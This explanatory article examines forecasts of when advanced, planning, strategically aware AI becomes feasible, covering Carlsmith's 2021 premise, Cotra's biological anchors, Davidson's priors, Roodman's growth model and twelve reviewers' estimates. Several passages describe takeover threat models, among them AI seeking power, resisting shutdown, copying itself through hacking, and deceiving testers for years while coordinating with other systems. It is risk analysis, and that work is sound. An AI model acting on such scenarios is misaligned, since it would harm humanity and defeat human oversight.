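# Forecasts of when advanced, planning, strategically aware AI becomes feasible

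## What exactly is being forecast

An APS system is a hypothetical AI system with three properties: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in April 2021 in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which examines whether AI systems could permanently take power from humanity. Its argument has six premises. The first is a forecast that by 2070 it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.

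He gave this timelines premise a probability of 65 per cent. Invited reviewers, a panel of superforecasters (people with strong measured records in forecasting tournaments) and many readers then gave their own estimates, which vary widely. Some of that variation reflects disagreement about the pace of AI progress, but some may come from the premise's wording, which leaves much open to interpretation. This section therefore examines each term in turn.

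### Advanced capability

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that, when done at a high level, give significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, business, military and political strategy, hacking, and persuasion or manipulation.

The comparison is with the best humans, so matching an average professional would not be enough. The system must also come close to fully automating the tasks, and on that reading software that only makes a good scientist faster does not qualify. But it needs to do this for just "some set of tasks", so a system that hacked better than any person alive could qualify even if it were mediocre at everything else.

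Carlsmith chose this threshold to pick out systems whose combined attempts to gain power would be worth taking seriously as a route to the disempowerment of nearly everyone. He did not think this required artificial general intelligence, or superintelligence, meaning a mind far beyond humans in almost every domain. A specialized system could be dangerous enough. One that was very good at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread widely, one skilled in biology could design a new virus, and one skilled at manipulation could swing an election.

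Carlsmith's threshold is low enough to include systems that might threaten nobody. He described it as closer to necessary than to sufficient for danger, and added that he had never heard of a good capability threshold that was both and doubted that one exists. If he had to choose a sharper threshold, he would take the point at which unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he thought the danger could arise before then. A lower threshold makes it more likely that APS systems become feasible by 2070, but makes catastrophe less likely given that they do. In the forum thread where he published the draft, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith (2021) called the timelines premise "fairly weak", meaning that it claims comparatively little and so is one of the less likely places for the argument to fail.

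The phrase "today's world" is vague. Which skills bring power depends on the surrounding society and technology, which can change a great deal in fifty years. Carlsmith accepted the vagueness and told readers who wanted a more exact definition to supply their own. That was reasonable for his argument, which doesn't depend on the details, but it makes forecasts harder to compare, because two people who picture different machines can give different probabilities.

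Many small programs working together can also count as one APS system. Carlsmith's example is a set of programs that automates a chief executive's long-term planning. One program predicts how a plan would affect the company's earnings. Another generates plans that the predictor scores highly, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the approved plan into jobs for further programs. The combined system plans for high earnings within the law, although no single component has that goal. Its designers intended this planning, whereas in other cases planning might arise by accident.

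Not every collection of programs qualifies. Carlsmith thought it quite possible that the economy would come to run on specialised programs that, even in combination, never amount to a strategically aware planner. It is also less clear whether a system counts if people keep some of the sub-tasks, including oversight, since it is then not fully automated. But Carlsmith suspected that if the human's part does not constrain what the whole system does, it may make little difference whether a person or a program performs it.

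### Agentic planning

A system engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. A "model" here is an internal representation of how things work that is good enough to predict what an action would lead to. Carlsmith's central examples are a person planning a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, and a person working out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. Pulling a hand off a hot stove is closer to a reflex than to agentic planning.

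He broke planning into two steps. The planner uses a model that connects possible actions with their outcomes, then selects the actions whose outcomes rate highly by some criteria. A system must approximate these steps closely enough that someone who assumed it followed them would usually predict its behaviour correctly, but it need not have separate parts that perform them. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, says in its summary of the argument that human cognition counts, though it is probably not just a planning algorithm.

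Several game-playing programs from the company DeepMind plan in this sense, including AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and its successor AlphaZero. Another, MuZero, learns a model of the game it is playing, whether chess, Go, shogi or an Atari video game, and uses that model to plan its next actions. Carlsmith also included various self-driving cars, as he understood them.

A thermostat does not count as a planning system. People may say that it is "trying" to keep a room at a set temperature, but it does nothing close to using a model of the world to choose among actions. Carlsmith emphasized planning partly because people talk loosely about a microwave trying to heat food, but are much less tempted to say that it plans to. Bottle caps, balls rolling downhill and robots that twitch at random don't count either. Nor do forest fires, although some proposed definitions of agency would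 include them because a fire brings about much the same result under many different conditions.

A text predictor that merely writes out a plan does not qualify either. Carlsmith imagined giving a program like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, an opening line that announces an excellent business plan. The program might continue with a good plan, but it would not have written the plan in order to choose outputs that serve an objective of its own. He thought such a program might still do something like agentic planning while producing its text, but the text alone would not show whether it had. He was also unsure about AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft player. It carried out complex strategies over long games, but he could not tell how far it represented the long-run consequences of its moves.

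Beyond these cases, Carlsmith listed a number of things that he was *not* assuming, and the list makes the category much wider than the phrase "AI agent" might suggest:

- The system need not have an explicitly represented goal function, or maximise anything.
- It need not plan all the time, or hold goals that last beyond the task somebody has given it.
- It need not be able to modify itself or go on learning.
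- It need not act in the outside world directly. A system that can only answer questions can still be an agentic planner.
- It need not be easy for an observer to tell whether the system is planning.

The last item causes trouble for the forecast, because it means that an APS system could exist without anyone being sure of it.

### Strategic awareness

Planning by itself is common and mostly harmless. An agentic planner has strategic awareness only if the models it plans with are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment. Carlsmith's two test questions are what would happen if the system had access to more computing power, and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. The models a strategically aware system plans with would let it answer such questions about as well as a human could.

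AlphaGo fails this test because its models cover only the Go board, so its planning cannot take account of the advantages of a second data centre. Carlsmith did not discuss MuZero separately here, but it fails for the same reason, since its models cover only the game. He thought self-driving cars fail too. As he understood them, they combine route-finding on a rather limited map of the world with short-range predictions about traffic, though he said he had not investigated this.

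A text predictor that understood very well how governments, companies and data centres work would still lack strategic awareness in this sense unless it used that knowledge to form plans. Carlsmith expected such knowledge to be hard to withhold, however, because a system trained on huge quantities of internet text seemed to him unlikely to stay ignorant of its own situation.

Carlsmith included this property, like agentic planning, because his argument depends on AI systems seeking power as a means to their goals. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a system with badly chosen goals has a reason to seek it, but only a system that can recognise that power is useful will respond to that reason, and AlphaGo, for example, cannot. Strategic awareness comes in degrees, and he set no threshold beyond the rough comparison with humans.

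In 2021 he judged that existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, or strategic awareness, or both.

### Possible and financially feasible

The timelines premise concerns whether people will be able to build APS systems, so it can be true even if nobody builds, sells or uses one. Carlsmith did not say this explicitly, but it follows from the structure of his argument, because he gave separate probabilities to later premises about the incentives to build such systems and about their deployment. He gave a 20 per cent chance that strong incentives would be missing even if APS systems were feasible. In that case, the premise would be true while the economy ran almost entirely on other kinds of AI.

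If several companies in 2065 know how to build an APS system and can afford to, but a treaty or a lack of customers stops them, the feasibility forecast has still come true. A forecast that APS systems will be on the market by the same date requires more to happen, so it should usually have a lower probability.

Neither the passage on timelines nor the one on probabilities contains a price or any indication of whose budget matters, so how much money counts as "financially feasible" is open. The phrase could describe a product that a company could develop at a profit, or a project that a large government could fund if it wanted to badly enough. The second reading could make the premise true years earlier. Carlsmith once described the question as whether humans will learn to create such systems by 2070, which suggests that he was thinking mainly of know-how and included cost to exclude things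 that are possible only in principle.

Carlsmith picked 2070 because he and many of his readers, or their children, could expect to live to see whether the claims were right, and he wanted to keep that vividly in mind. The year has no technical significance, and his main arguments do not depend on it. Timing does affect how much one can learn from present-day machines, since systems that arrive soon will probably resemble them more than systems that arrive in fifty years.

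### The first of six premises

Carlsmith used the timelines premise to begin an argument that ends in existential catastrophe, which he understood, following the philosopher Toby Ord, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The whole argument concerns the period up to 2070. In shortened form, with the probability he gave each premise in 2021, it runs:

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65 per cent).
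2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80 per cent).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy (40 per cent).
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways with a high impact, for instance by causing more than a trillion dollars of damage between them (65 per cent).
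5. This will grow to the point of permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity (40 per cent).
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Every number after the first is a conditional probability, which assumes that the earlier claims are true. Carlsmith's 80 per cent for incentives applies only if APS systems have become feasible, so his probability for feasibility and strong incentives together is 65 per cent of 80 per cent, or 52 per cent. Multiplying all six numbers gives a probability of roughly 5 per cent for the catastrophe. He raised this estimate to above 10 per cent in a note of May 2022.

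A forecaster's probability for a premise can change when it is conditional on different assumptions, even if their view of the world stays the same. In an appendix, Carlsmith compressed the argument into three premises and dropped the one about incentives. His probability that safe systems would be much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones then fell from 40 to 35 per cent, because fewer flawed systems would look attractive enough to deploy if strong incentives are not assumed. His probability for the timelines premise stayed at 65 per cent.

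Some commenters on Carlsmith's draft distrusted its method of splitting a claim into steps and giving each a probability. Rob Bensinger found 95 per cent confidence that no such catastrophe would happen far too high, and suspected the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which cautious probabilities for many steps produce a misleadingly small number. Ben Pace also thought the method would obscure the truth. Carlsmith agreed that it had risks, since people find it hard to imagine properly that the earlier premises have come true, they hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, and the conclusion can hold even if a premise fails. But he answered that judging the conclusion in one go can hide how many things have to happen. Gregory Lewis pointed out that good forecasters often break questions down like this, though he could not recall doing it with more than four steps.

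The dispute matters a lot for Carlsmith's overall estimate of about 5 per cent but little for the timelines premise, which comes first and so isn't conditional on any of the others. Someone can forecast when this kind of AI becomes feasible while rejecting every later premise. If the other five probabilities stayed the same, certainty about feasibility would raise the overall estimate only to about 8 per cent.

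### What the percentages mean

A figure such as 65 per cent is a credence, a person's degree of confidence in a claim. It is not a measured frequency, because there are no comparable centuries to count. Someone with a credence of 65 per cent should consider 65 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim turns out true. Carlsmith called his credences rough and unstable. His central estimate of the overall risk moved between about 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood and which considerations he had been thinking about.

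He also warned that he had not stated the premises precisely enough for the kind of forecast used in prediction markets, where people trade on whether an event will happen and need a rule for deciding afterwards whether it did. Without such a rule, two people could agree on every fact about the world in 2070 and still disagree about whether the feasibility premise had come true. The rule would have to specify which tasks bring significant power, what price counts as feasible, and how to establish that a system plans. It would also have to cover the case in which the systems are feasible but nobody has built one to examine.

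Carlsmith published numbers anyway because he thought phrases like "significant risk" were worse. A number lets other people see where they disagree. He noted that even if interpretations vary from person to person, each person can at least keep to one while working through the premises. He encouraged others to write more precise versions but cautioned that too much precision can leave out scenarios that ought to count. Some of his invited reviewers later criticised the definition of APS systems itself.

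### Three other milestones

Most published forecasts of advanced AI are about something other than APS systems, and three terms recur. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed meaning. Carlsmith found people using it for human-level AI, for a human-like ability to learn new tasks, and sometimes for little more than "the big AI thing", so what an AGI date means depends on the forecaster's definition. High-level machine intelligence, the milestone in a series of surveys of AI researchers, is reached when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution.

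## Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of 65 per cent by 2070

Carlsmith devoted about a page of his report to the likelihood of APS systems by 2070, and most of that page lists other people's forecasts. He called such forecasts difficult and "fuzzily defined" and did not dwell on them, because his main interest was in the later premises. He described his own estimate of "something like 65%" as a subjective forecast of the trajectory of AI progress, which drew on recent studies at Open Philanthropy and on expert and personal opinion. He did not set out the reasoning behind the figure, so readers cannot recompute it, but they can still use the evidence he cited to judge whether it is reasonable.

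### The evidence he listed

Carlsmith gave five figures from three sources:

| Source | Milestone | Probability or date |
|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra's model (2020) | Transformative AI by 2070 | Over 65% |
| Metaculus, April 2021 | "Human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040 | 54% |
| Metaculus, April 2021 | First AGI publicly known | Median 2038 |
| Survey of AI experts, 2017 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066 | Over 30% or over 50%, depending on the wording |
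| Survey of AI experts, 2017 | Full automation of labour by 2066 | 3% or 10%, depending on the wording |

Metaculus is a public website that collects and combines forecasts from its users. Their median date for AGI is 2038, so they presumably put well over half their probability before 2070, which suggests a number at least as high as Carlsmith's. The survey suggests a lower number, but it is hard to interpret. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every job too, so the last two rows of the table should show similar numbers. They differ by a factor of at least three. Carlsmith noticed that the experts' views were inconsistent and advised against giving the specific numbers much weight.

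No row of the table is about APS systems. Carlsmith referred readers to three studies by his Open Philanthropy colleagues Cotra, Tom Davidson and David Roodman for the views behind his estimate.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra posted her study in September 2020 as a *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that its numbers were "very much in flux" and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. To forecast when transformative AI will arrive, she estimated when an AI project could afford enough computing power, or compute, to train a "transformative model". This is a single model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies of it were running. She measured compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP.

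Cotra began with the amount of compute that such training would take using the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knows this figure, so she used the human brain as a guide, because it proves that general intelligence is possible. She worked out six estimates, which she called biological anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, set them out in a 2022 explainer:

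| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A network with a brain's processing power and as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
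| Neural network, long horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the possibility that all six estimates are far too low.

Cotra gave the neural-network anchors most of the weight. She assumed a model that does about as much computation as a brain for each second of experience, with a ratio of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to computation typical of existing networks. She then used measured trends to estimate how much training data a network of that size would need. The amount depends heavily on how long it takes to find out whether a change to the model has improved it. This feedback is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that learns to run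 companies. Cotra called this delay the effective horizon length and considered it the largest source of uncertainty in her forecasting model.

She then estimated how much compute a project could afford in each later year. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years, and that the price of compute would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. She also assumed that, from 2025, spending on the largest training runs would double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

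Cotra's probability for any year is the share of her distribution that a project could afford by then. It came to about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. It reached 50 per cent in 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Linear interpolation between the 2050 and 2100 figures gives 59 per cent by 2070. The curve probably climbs faster in the earlier decades, which would make the actual figure higher and consistent with Carlsmith's "over 65".

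Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute, but she made one large error by underestimating how fast algorithms would improve. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compared her forecast with growth rates that Epoch AI had measured since. She had expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the measured rate was about 200 per cent. Altogether, the compute effectively available for training had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in her model.

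The medium-horizon anchor is about 300 billion times GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP. A simplified calculation assumes that growth is steady and never reaches the ceilings. At 3.6-fold a year, closing that gap takes about 21 years, until around 2041. At 10.7-fold a year, it takes 11 years, until around 2031. Alexander cites a fuller recalculation by John Crox, who in 2025 put the measured rates into a descendant of Cotra's model and got a date of 2030 for AGI.

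Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that by 2019 researchers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less compute. The compute needed had therefore halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate because she reasoned that researchers can tune their methods to a narrow benchmark in a way they cannot for a transformative model. Using Hernandez and Brown's rate would not have corrected the forecast, since a halving every 16 months is an improvement of only about 68 per cent a year. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on old ones such as AlexNet's, where researchers have already made the easy gains.

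Other critics objected to the anchors themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, did not believe such guesses had any connection to reality, and he expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks no shift that large has happened yet, though some of his readers disagree and point to models that improve by computing longer before they answer. He also reports that the choice of anchors made little difference. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and a model with only the brain anchor at a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date.

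If Cotra's method is sound, the mistake in its growth rates made the "over 65" per cent figure for 2070 too low, so correcting it doesn't weaken Carlsmith's estimate. Cotra had also warned that the model probably gave too little probability to later dates, because researchers might have found other routes to transformative AI by then. Correcting the growth rates doesn't help if the method itself is unsound.

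### Davidson's reference classes

Davidson (2021), *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, leaves out almost everything in Cotra's model. Davidson estimates how likely someone should think AGI is in the next few years if they know very little about AI except that researchers have been trying to build AGI for some decades without success. In an introduction to the report, he defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than it would cost to pay the human. He dated the start of the attempt to 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field.

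He treated each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. He based the chance for the first trial on reference classes (groups of comparable cases), such as other ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. Each year of failure then lowers the estimate, because a long run of failures suggests that the problem is hard.

In the simplest version, if the chance on the first trial is *p* and *n* trials have failed, the chance on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 1/*p*). The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1/*p* − 1). Davidson favoured a *p* of about 1 in 300 for calendar years. With 64 failed years between 1956 and 2020, the chance of success is 16/379, or about 4 per cent, in the 16 years to 2036 and 50/413, or about 12 per cent, in the 50 years to 2070.

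Besides years, Davidson also counted trials by the work of researchers and the compute that went into AI. Both were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain many more trials by those measures, which raises the probability. Combining the three definitions, he reached a central estimate of 8 per cent for AGI by 2036, as Epoch AI reports in a companion explainer. He chose 2036 so that his estimate could be easily compared with that of Holden Karnofsky, the head of Open Philanthropy, who in 2016 had put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years above 10 per cent.

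Other inputs that Davidson considered plausible give probabilities of AGI by 2036 ranging from 1 to 18 per cent. For AGI by 2100, an AI-written abstract of Davidson's report gives a central estimate of 20 per cent and a range of 5 to 35 per cent.

It is unclear what counts as the first attempt at AGI, and a year of research in 1960 was not the same kind of trial as a year in 2020. The calendar-year version also ignores how close the machines of 2020 were to AGI. Davidson left that evidence out on purpose because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust, so his number can't serve as a complete forecast.

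### Roodman's growth model

Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) uses estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, going back to 10,000 BCE. It fits an equation to them that allows for random shocks but does not include AI.

Under ordinary exponential growth, every doubling of output takes the same time. Over the long run of history, the doublings have come faster and faster, and Roodman's equation lets the growth rate rise as the economy gets bigger. Output can then become infinite in a finite time. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next 50, the next 25, and so on, output becomes infinite after 200 years. In Roodman's fitted model, the median year for this is 2047.

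Output cannot become infinite, and Roodman treated the result as a sign of an unstable system that could change drastically. One common explanation of the historical pattern is a feedback loop in which more output supports more people, who have more ideas, which raise output again. The loop weakened when richer societies began to have fewer children. The study is relevant to AI because machines that could replace human workers and researchers might restore the loop.

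The model's equation implies accelerating growth, but world growth has not sped up for about half a century. The shape of its curve also depends on very rough guesses at figures for the distant past. Even if the curve is right, it gives a date for a change in the economy without identifying the cause. For someone forecasting APS systems, its main use is to answer the objection that an enormous change this century would have no precedent.

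### Getting from the studies to 65 per cent

The three studies imply different probabilities for 2070. Cotra's is over 65 per cent. Davidson's central estimates of 8 per cent by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100 suggest about 14 per cent. Roodman's median of 2047 would put the probability above 50 per cent if taken literally as a date for AI. The average of Cotra's and Davidson's numbers is about 40 per cent, so to reach 65 per cent Carlsmith must have given most weight to Cotra's model, Metaculus, or his own sense of how fast AI was moving.

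Carlsmith's higher estimate seems defensible, since Davidson meant his own as something to update from. Going from 14 per cent to 65 per cent multiplies the odds by about eleven. To justify that update, the evidence Davidson left out, such as the success of ever-larger neural networks, must be about eleven times more likely if the technology arrives by 2070 than if it does not. That is a strong claim but not an absurd one. The required update is smaller if APS systems are easier to build than Davidson's AGI.

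A commenter on Cotra's post objected to any averaging of forecasts, such as splitting the difference between a date from her model and one from trends in world output. He thought people should instead start from Cotra's framework and change the parts they disagree with. Her model can accommodate a lot of disagreement. For example, someone who thinks data is the real constraint can raise the training requirement and replace the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. If Carlsmith made any such adjustments, he didn't publish them.

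Carlsmith's inputs are also less independent than they may appear. All three studies came from his colleagues, and Cotra took her figure for the brain's computing power from an earlier Open Philanthropy report that Carlsmith wrote. He acknowledged that the people he talked to most about these issues were "*heavily* selected" for being concerned about them, and that this probably coloured his thinking in ways that were hard to correct. He said he had tried to allow for it "hazily" in his probabilities.

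### Whether less than 10 per cent is "weirdly confident"

Carlsmith could imagine going somewhat below 65 per cent, but he thought that an estimate below 10 per cent, for example, would be "weirdly confident". It would mean being more than 90 per cent sure that nobody will be able to build APS systems for almost fifty years. He added that the difficulty of such forecasts is no reason to assume a very low probability.

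Carlsmith's own list contains figures at or below that line. Experts in 2017 gave full automation of labour a 3 per cent or 10 per cent chance by 2066. But full automation covers every job, and the bar for APS systems is much lower, so someone could consistently give full automation 3 per cent and APS systems 65 per cent.

Davidson's study is a bigger problem for the remark. Its central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2070 are only slightly above 10 per cent, and its low-end inputs give about 5 per cent even by 2100. Someone who accepted those inputs and saw no sign that AI was unusually close would give a probability well below 10 per cent without claiming any special knowledge. Carlsmith is right that ignorance alone does not justify a low number, but ignorance combined with a low base rate can. However, Davidson's AGI has to match people at virtually everything, so his method would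 give a higher probability for APS systems.

A forecaster can also get below 10 per cent by combining moderate doubts. For example, a 50 per cent chance of advanced capability by 2070, 40 per cent for agentic planning given advanced capability, and 45 per cent for strategic awareness given both multiply to 9 per cent. The weakness of this estimate is that the three properties probably come together, since it's hard to see how a system could outdo the best human military strategists without planning or without understanding how power works.

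The remark holds up reasonably well as a judgement about the evidence available in 2021. Anyone whose estimate was below 10 per cent needed a positive reason to set Cotra's model aside or to doubt that capable systems would plan, and saying that nobody can know was not enough. The remark does not bear on estimates between 10 and 65 per cent, and Davidson's study would have largely supported a sceptic who estimated 25 per cent.

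### Using a transformative AI forecast for APS systems

Cotra's figure is the only one in Carlsmith's list with a date of exactly 2070, but it is for transformative AI. Elsewhere in the report, Carlsmith wrote that a level of AI progress that disempowered everyone would count as transformative, but as "the result, not the cause". His argument instead needs a forecast of the machines that could cause such a change.

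Neither milestone guarantees the other. Specialised tools that never plan could transform the economy, and an APS system that excels only at hacking might become feasible decades before any such transformation. The probability of APS systems is therefore a sum of two parts:

P(APS) = P(APS | TAI) × P(TAI) + P(APS | no TAI) × P(no TAI)

Cotra's estimate for transformative AI (TAI) by 2070 is 65 per cent. If advanced, planning, strategically aware (APS) systems are 90 per cent likely with TAI and 20 per cent likely without it, their total probability is 58.5 + 7, or about 66 per cent, close to Carlsmith's 65. With 70 and 10 per cent, the total falls to 49 per cent, and with 95 and 50 per cent, it rises to 79 per cent. Cotra's number carries over unchanged only if TAI without APS systems is as likely as APS systems without TAI.

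Cotra's forecast and Carlsmith's premise use different terms, but both are about feasibility. She estimated when a project could afford to train a transformative model, whether or not anyone did. Carlsmith left "financially feasible" undefined, whereas Cotra set a spending ceiling of 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP, which was roughly 200 billion dollars a year at the time. Her transformative model is a single network that can do a very wide range of work, and it would be surprising if it could not plan. Her figure is therefore decent evidence about the feasibility of APS systems, though probably a little low, because it leaves out narrower systems that would also qualify.

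### How much the first premise moves the total

The other five premises multiply to 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 7.9 per cent, which is Carlsmith's probability of catastrophe by 2070 if APS systems become feasible by then. Multiplying this by his 65 per cent for the first premise gives a total of 5.1 per cent. The total would be 0.8 per cent if the first premise were 10 per cent likely, and 7.8 per cent if it were 99 per cent likely.

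Lowering the first premise could shrink Carlsmith's total a great deal, but even certainty about it would raise the total only to 7.9 per cent if the other premises stayed the same. His revision of the total to above 10 per cent in May 2022 must therefore also reflect a change in the later premises or in how he combined them. When he tried low and high estimates for all his premises, the total ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent, and most of the upper part of that range has to come from the later premises.

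This arithmetic assumes that the 7.9 per cent is the same for every forecaster, which is unlikely. People who give 99 per cent usually expect APS systems early, perhaps in the 2030s, whereas people who give 10 per cent mostly expect them, if at all, near the end of the period. The date matters for the later premises because Carlsmith's argument runs only to 2070. If APS systems first become feasible in 2068 rather than 2035, there are two years instead of thirty-five for companies to deploy them, for things to go badly wrong and for humanity to lose control permanently.

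An earlier date would also leave less time to make the systems safe. In explaining his third premise, Carlsmith noted that fifty years is a long time to make progress on that problem. He also expected tools for detecting and containing misbehaving AI to improve over time.

To see the size of the effect, suppose that the later premises multiply to 11 per cent when APS systems become feasible before 2045 and to 5.2 per cent when they become feasible between 2045 and 2070. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce Carlsmith's total if his 65 per cent divides into 30 points before 2045 and 35 after it. The other two rows show how the totals would change for forecasters with different dates:

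| First premise | Before 2045 | 2045 to 2070 | Total if the later premises are fixed | Total if they depend on the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 8 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 65% | 30 | 35 | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| 99% | 80 | 19 | 7.8% | 9.8% |

An early date would reduce the danger in one way. Carlsmith thought that a hostile system would find it much easier to seize factories, laboratories and weapons that run without people, and that the world may have many more of these by the time anyone builds APS systems. There would be fewer of them in 2035 than in 2065, which would lower the probability of his fifth premise, that the power-seeking grows until it disempowers nearly everyone.

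## The twelve invited reviewers

After Carlsmith made his draft public, Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review it. Twelve agreed to publish their comments, which Carlsmith posted with his replies in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Ten reviews appeared in December 2021. He added one by the forecaster Eli Lifland in October 2022 and one by the philosopher Ben Levinstein in July 2023. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format.

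According to a reply to a reader under the *Reviews* post, Open Philanthropy invited a few of the twelve because it expected them to have well-developed views that disagreed with the report in one direction or the other. It invited others to learn how thoughtful people from different backgrounds would react. A few more came through a note to the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, and the rest by miscellaneous routes. The reader had noticed the lack of mainstream machine-learning researchers. Open Philanthropy would have welcomed more of them, but their reaction was not its priority. The twelve are therefore not a sample of expert opinion. Inviting people because they disagree tends to widen the spread of answers, so the reviewers' reasons are more informative than the range of their numbers.

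Reviewers such as Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ben Garfinkel filled in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. In it, Open Philanthropy restated the three properties of an APS system, invited objections to them, and asked for a rough probability for the timelines premise. The reviewers had already seen Carlsmith's answers, which probably pulled some of them towards his numbers. Two gave exactly 65 per cent for the timelines premise, and Aschenbrenner repeated three of Carlsmith's five later probabilities unchanged.

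### The numbers

| Reviewer | APS systems feasible by 2070 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| David Wallace | 10% | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 30% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 12% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% |
| Nate Soares | 85% | Over 77% |
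| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 2% |
| Anonymous 2 | Over 99% | Below 0.001% |
| Carlsmith, for comparison | 65% | 5% |

Anonymous 1 is a software engineer on an AI research team, and Anonymous 2 is an academic computer scientist. Carlsmith noted that the reviewer who gave "over 99%" may have meant "over 0.99%", which would make the highest number in the table possibly the lowest.

Four reviewers gave a lower probability than Carlsmith, two gave the same and six gave a higher one. Nobody went below 10 per cent, the level at which Carlsmith had said an estimate would start to look "weirdly confident". The reviewers made their estimates at different times. Aschenbrenner's views date from about July 2021. If Levinstein wrote his review shortly before Carlsmith posted it, he had seen two more years of progress, including the release of GPT-4.

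The arguments about dates come mostly from Aschenbrenner, Wallace, Soares and Kokotajlo. Several reviewers offered none. Nanda, an AI safety researcher, wanted the report to discuss timelines more, but his other objections concern the decision to deploy. Tarsney and Levinstein also object mainly to the later premises.

### Reasons for expecting APS systems later

Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, gave the timelines premise a 25 per cent probability because he expected APS systems to arrive well after other very capable AI. He thought human-level AI in general was substantially more likely than APS systems, but gave no number. He described himself as "less steeped in the AI debate" and not an expert on this question.

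He thought that strategic awareness accounted for most of the difficulty and that it requires long-range planning, which he considered much harder than, for instance, human-level language use. He meant the kind of planning a system would need to deceive people for years. The system would have to appear harmless throughout extensive testing and then extensive real-world use. It would also have to coordinate with similar systems that were also pretending to be harmless, until together they had enough power to stop pretending.

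Carlsmith agreed that the planning probably had to be pretty sophisticated and that human-level language models would not automatically have it. But he said he was "explicitly forecasting something more advanced than human-level language models". He also denied that APS systems would need to coordinate with one another, and deception was not the only danger he had in mind.

Carlsmith's definition does not require a system to keep up a deception for years. Aschenbrenner's 25 per cent is therefore partly a forecast of something harder to build than the premise describes, and on a plain reading of the definition his number should probably be higher. This correction does not affect his claim about the order of events. Carlsmith replied that the target is more advanced than a language model, but that is compatible with its arriving much later, and he gave no reason to think the gap would be short.

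If Aschenbrenner had accepted a 65 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2070, his 25 per cent for APS systems would imply only a 38 per cent chance that they also become feasible by then, given that human-level AI does. Someone could therefore share Carlsmith's general view of AI progress and still give the timelines premise a much lower probability than he does.

Another of Aschenbrenner's answers is in tension with this one. He found it quite plausible that explosive economic growth driven by AI would require APS systems, because AI that only answers questions would probably still complement human labour instead of replacing it. If such growth does require APS systems, it cannot be more likely than they are by 2070. Anyone who accepts this and thinks transformative AI must bring such growth cannot consistently give APS systems a 25 per cent chance while accepting Cotra's probability of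 over 65 per cent for transformative AI.

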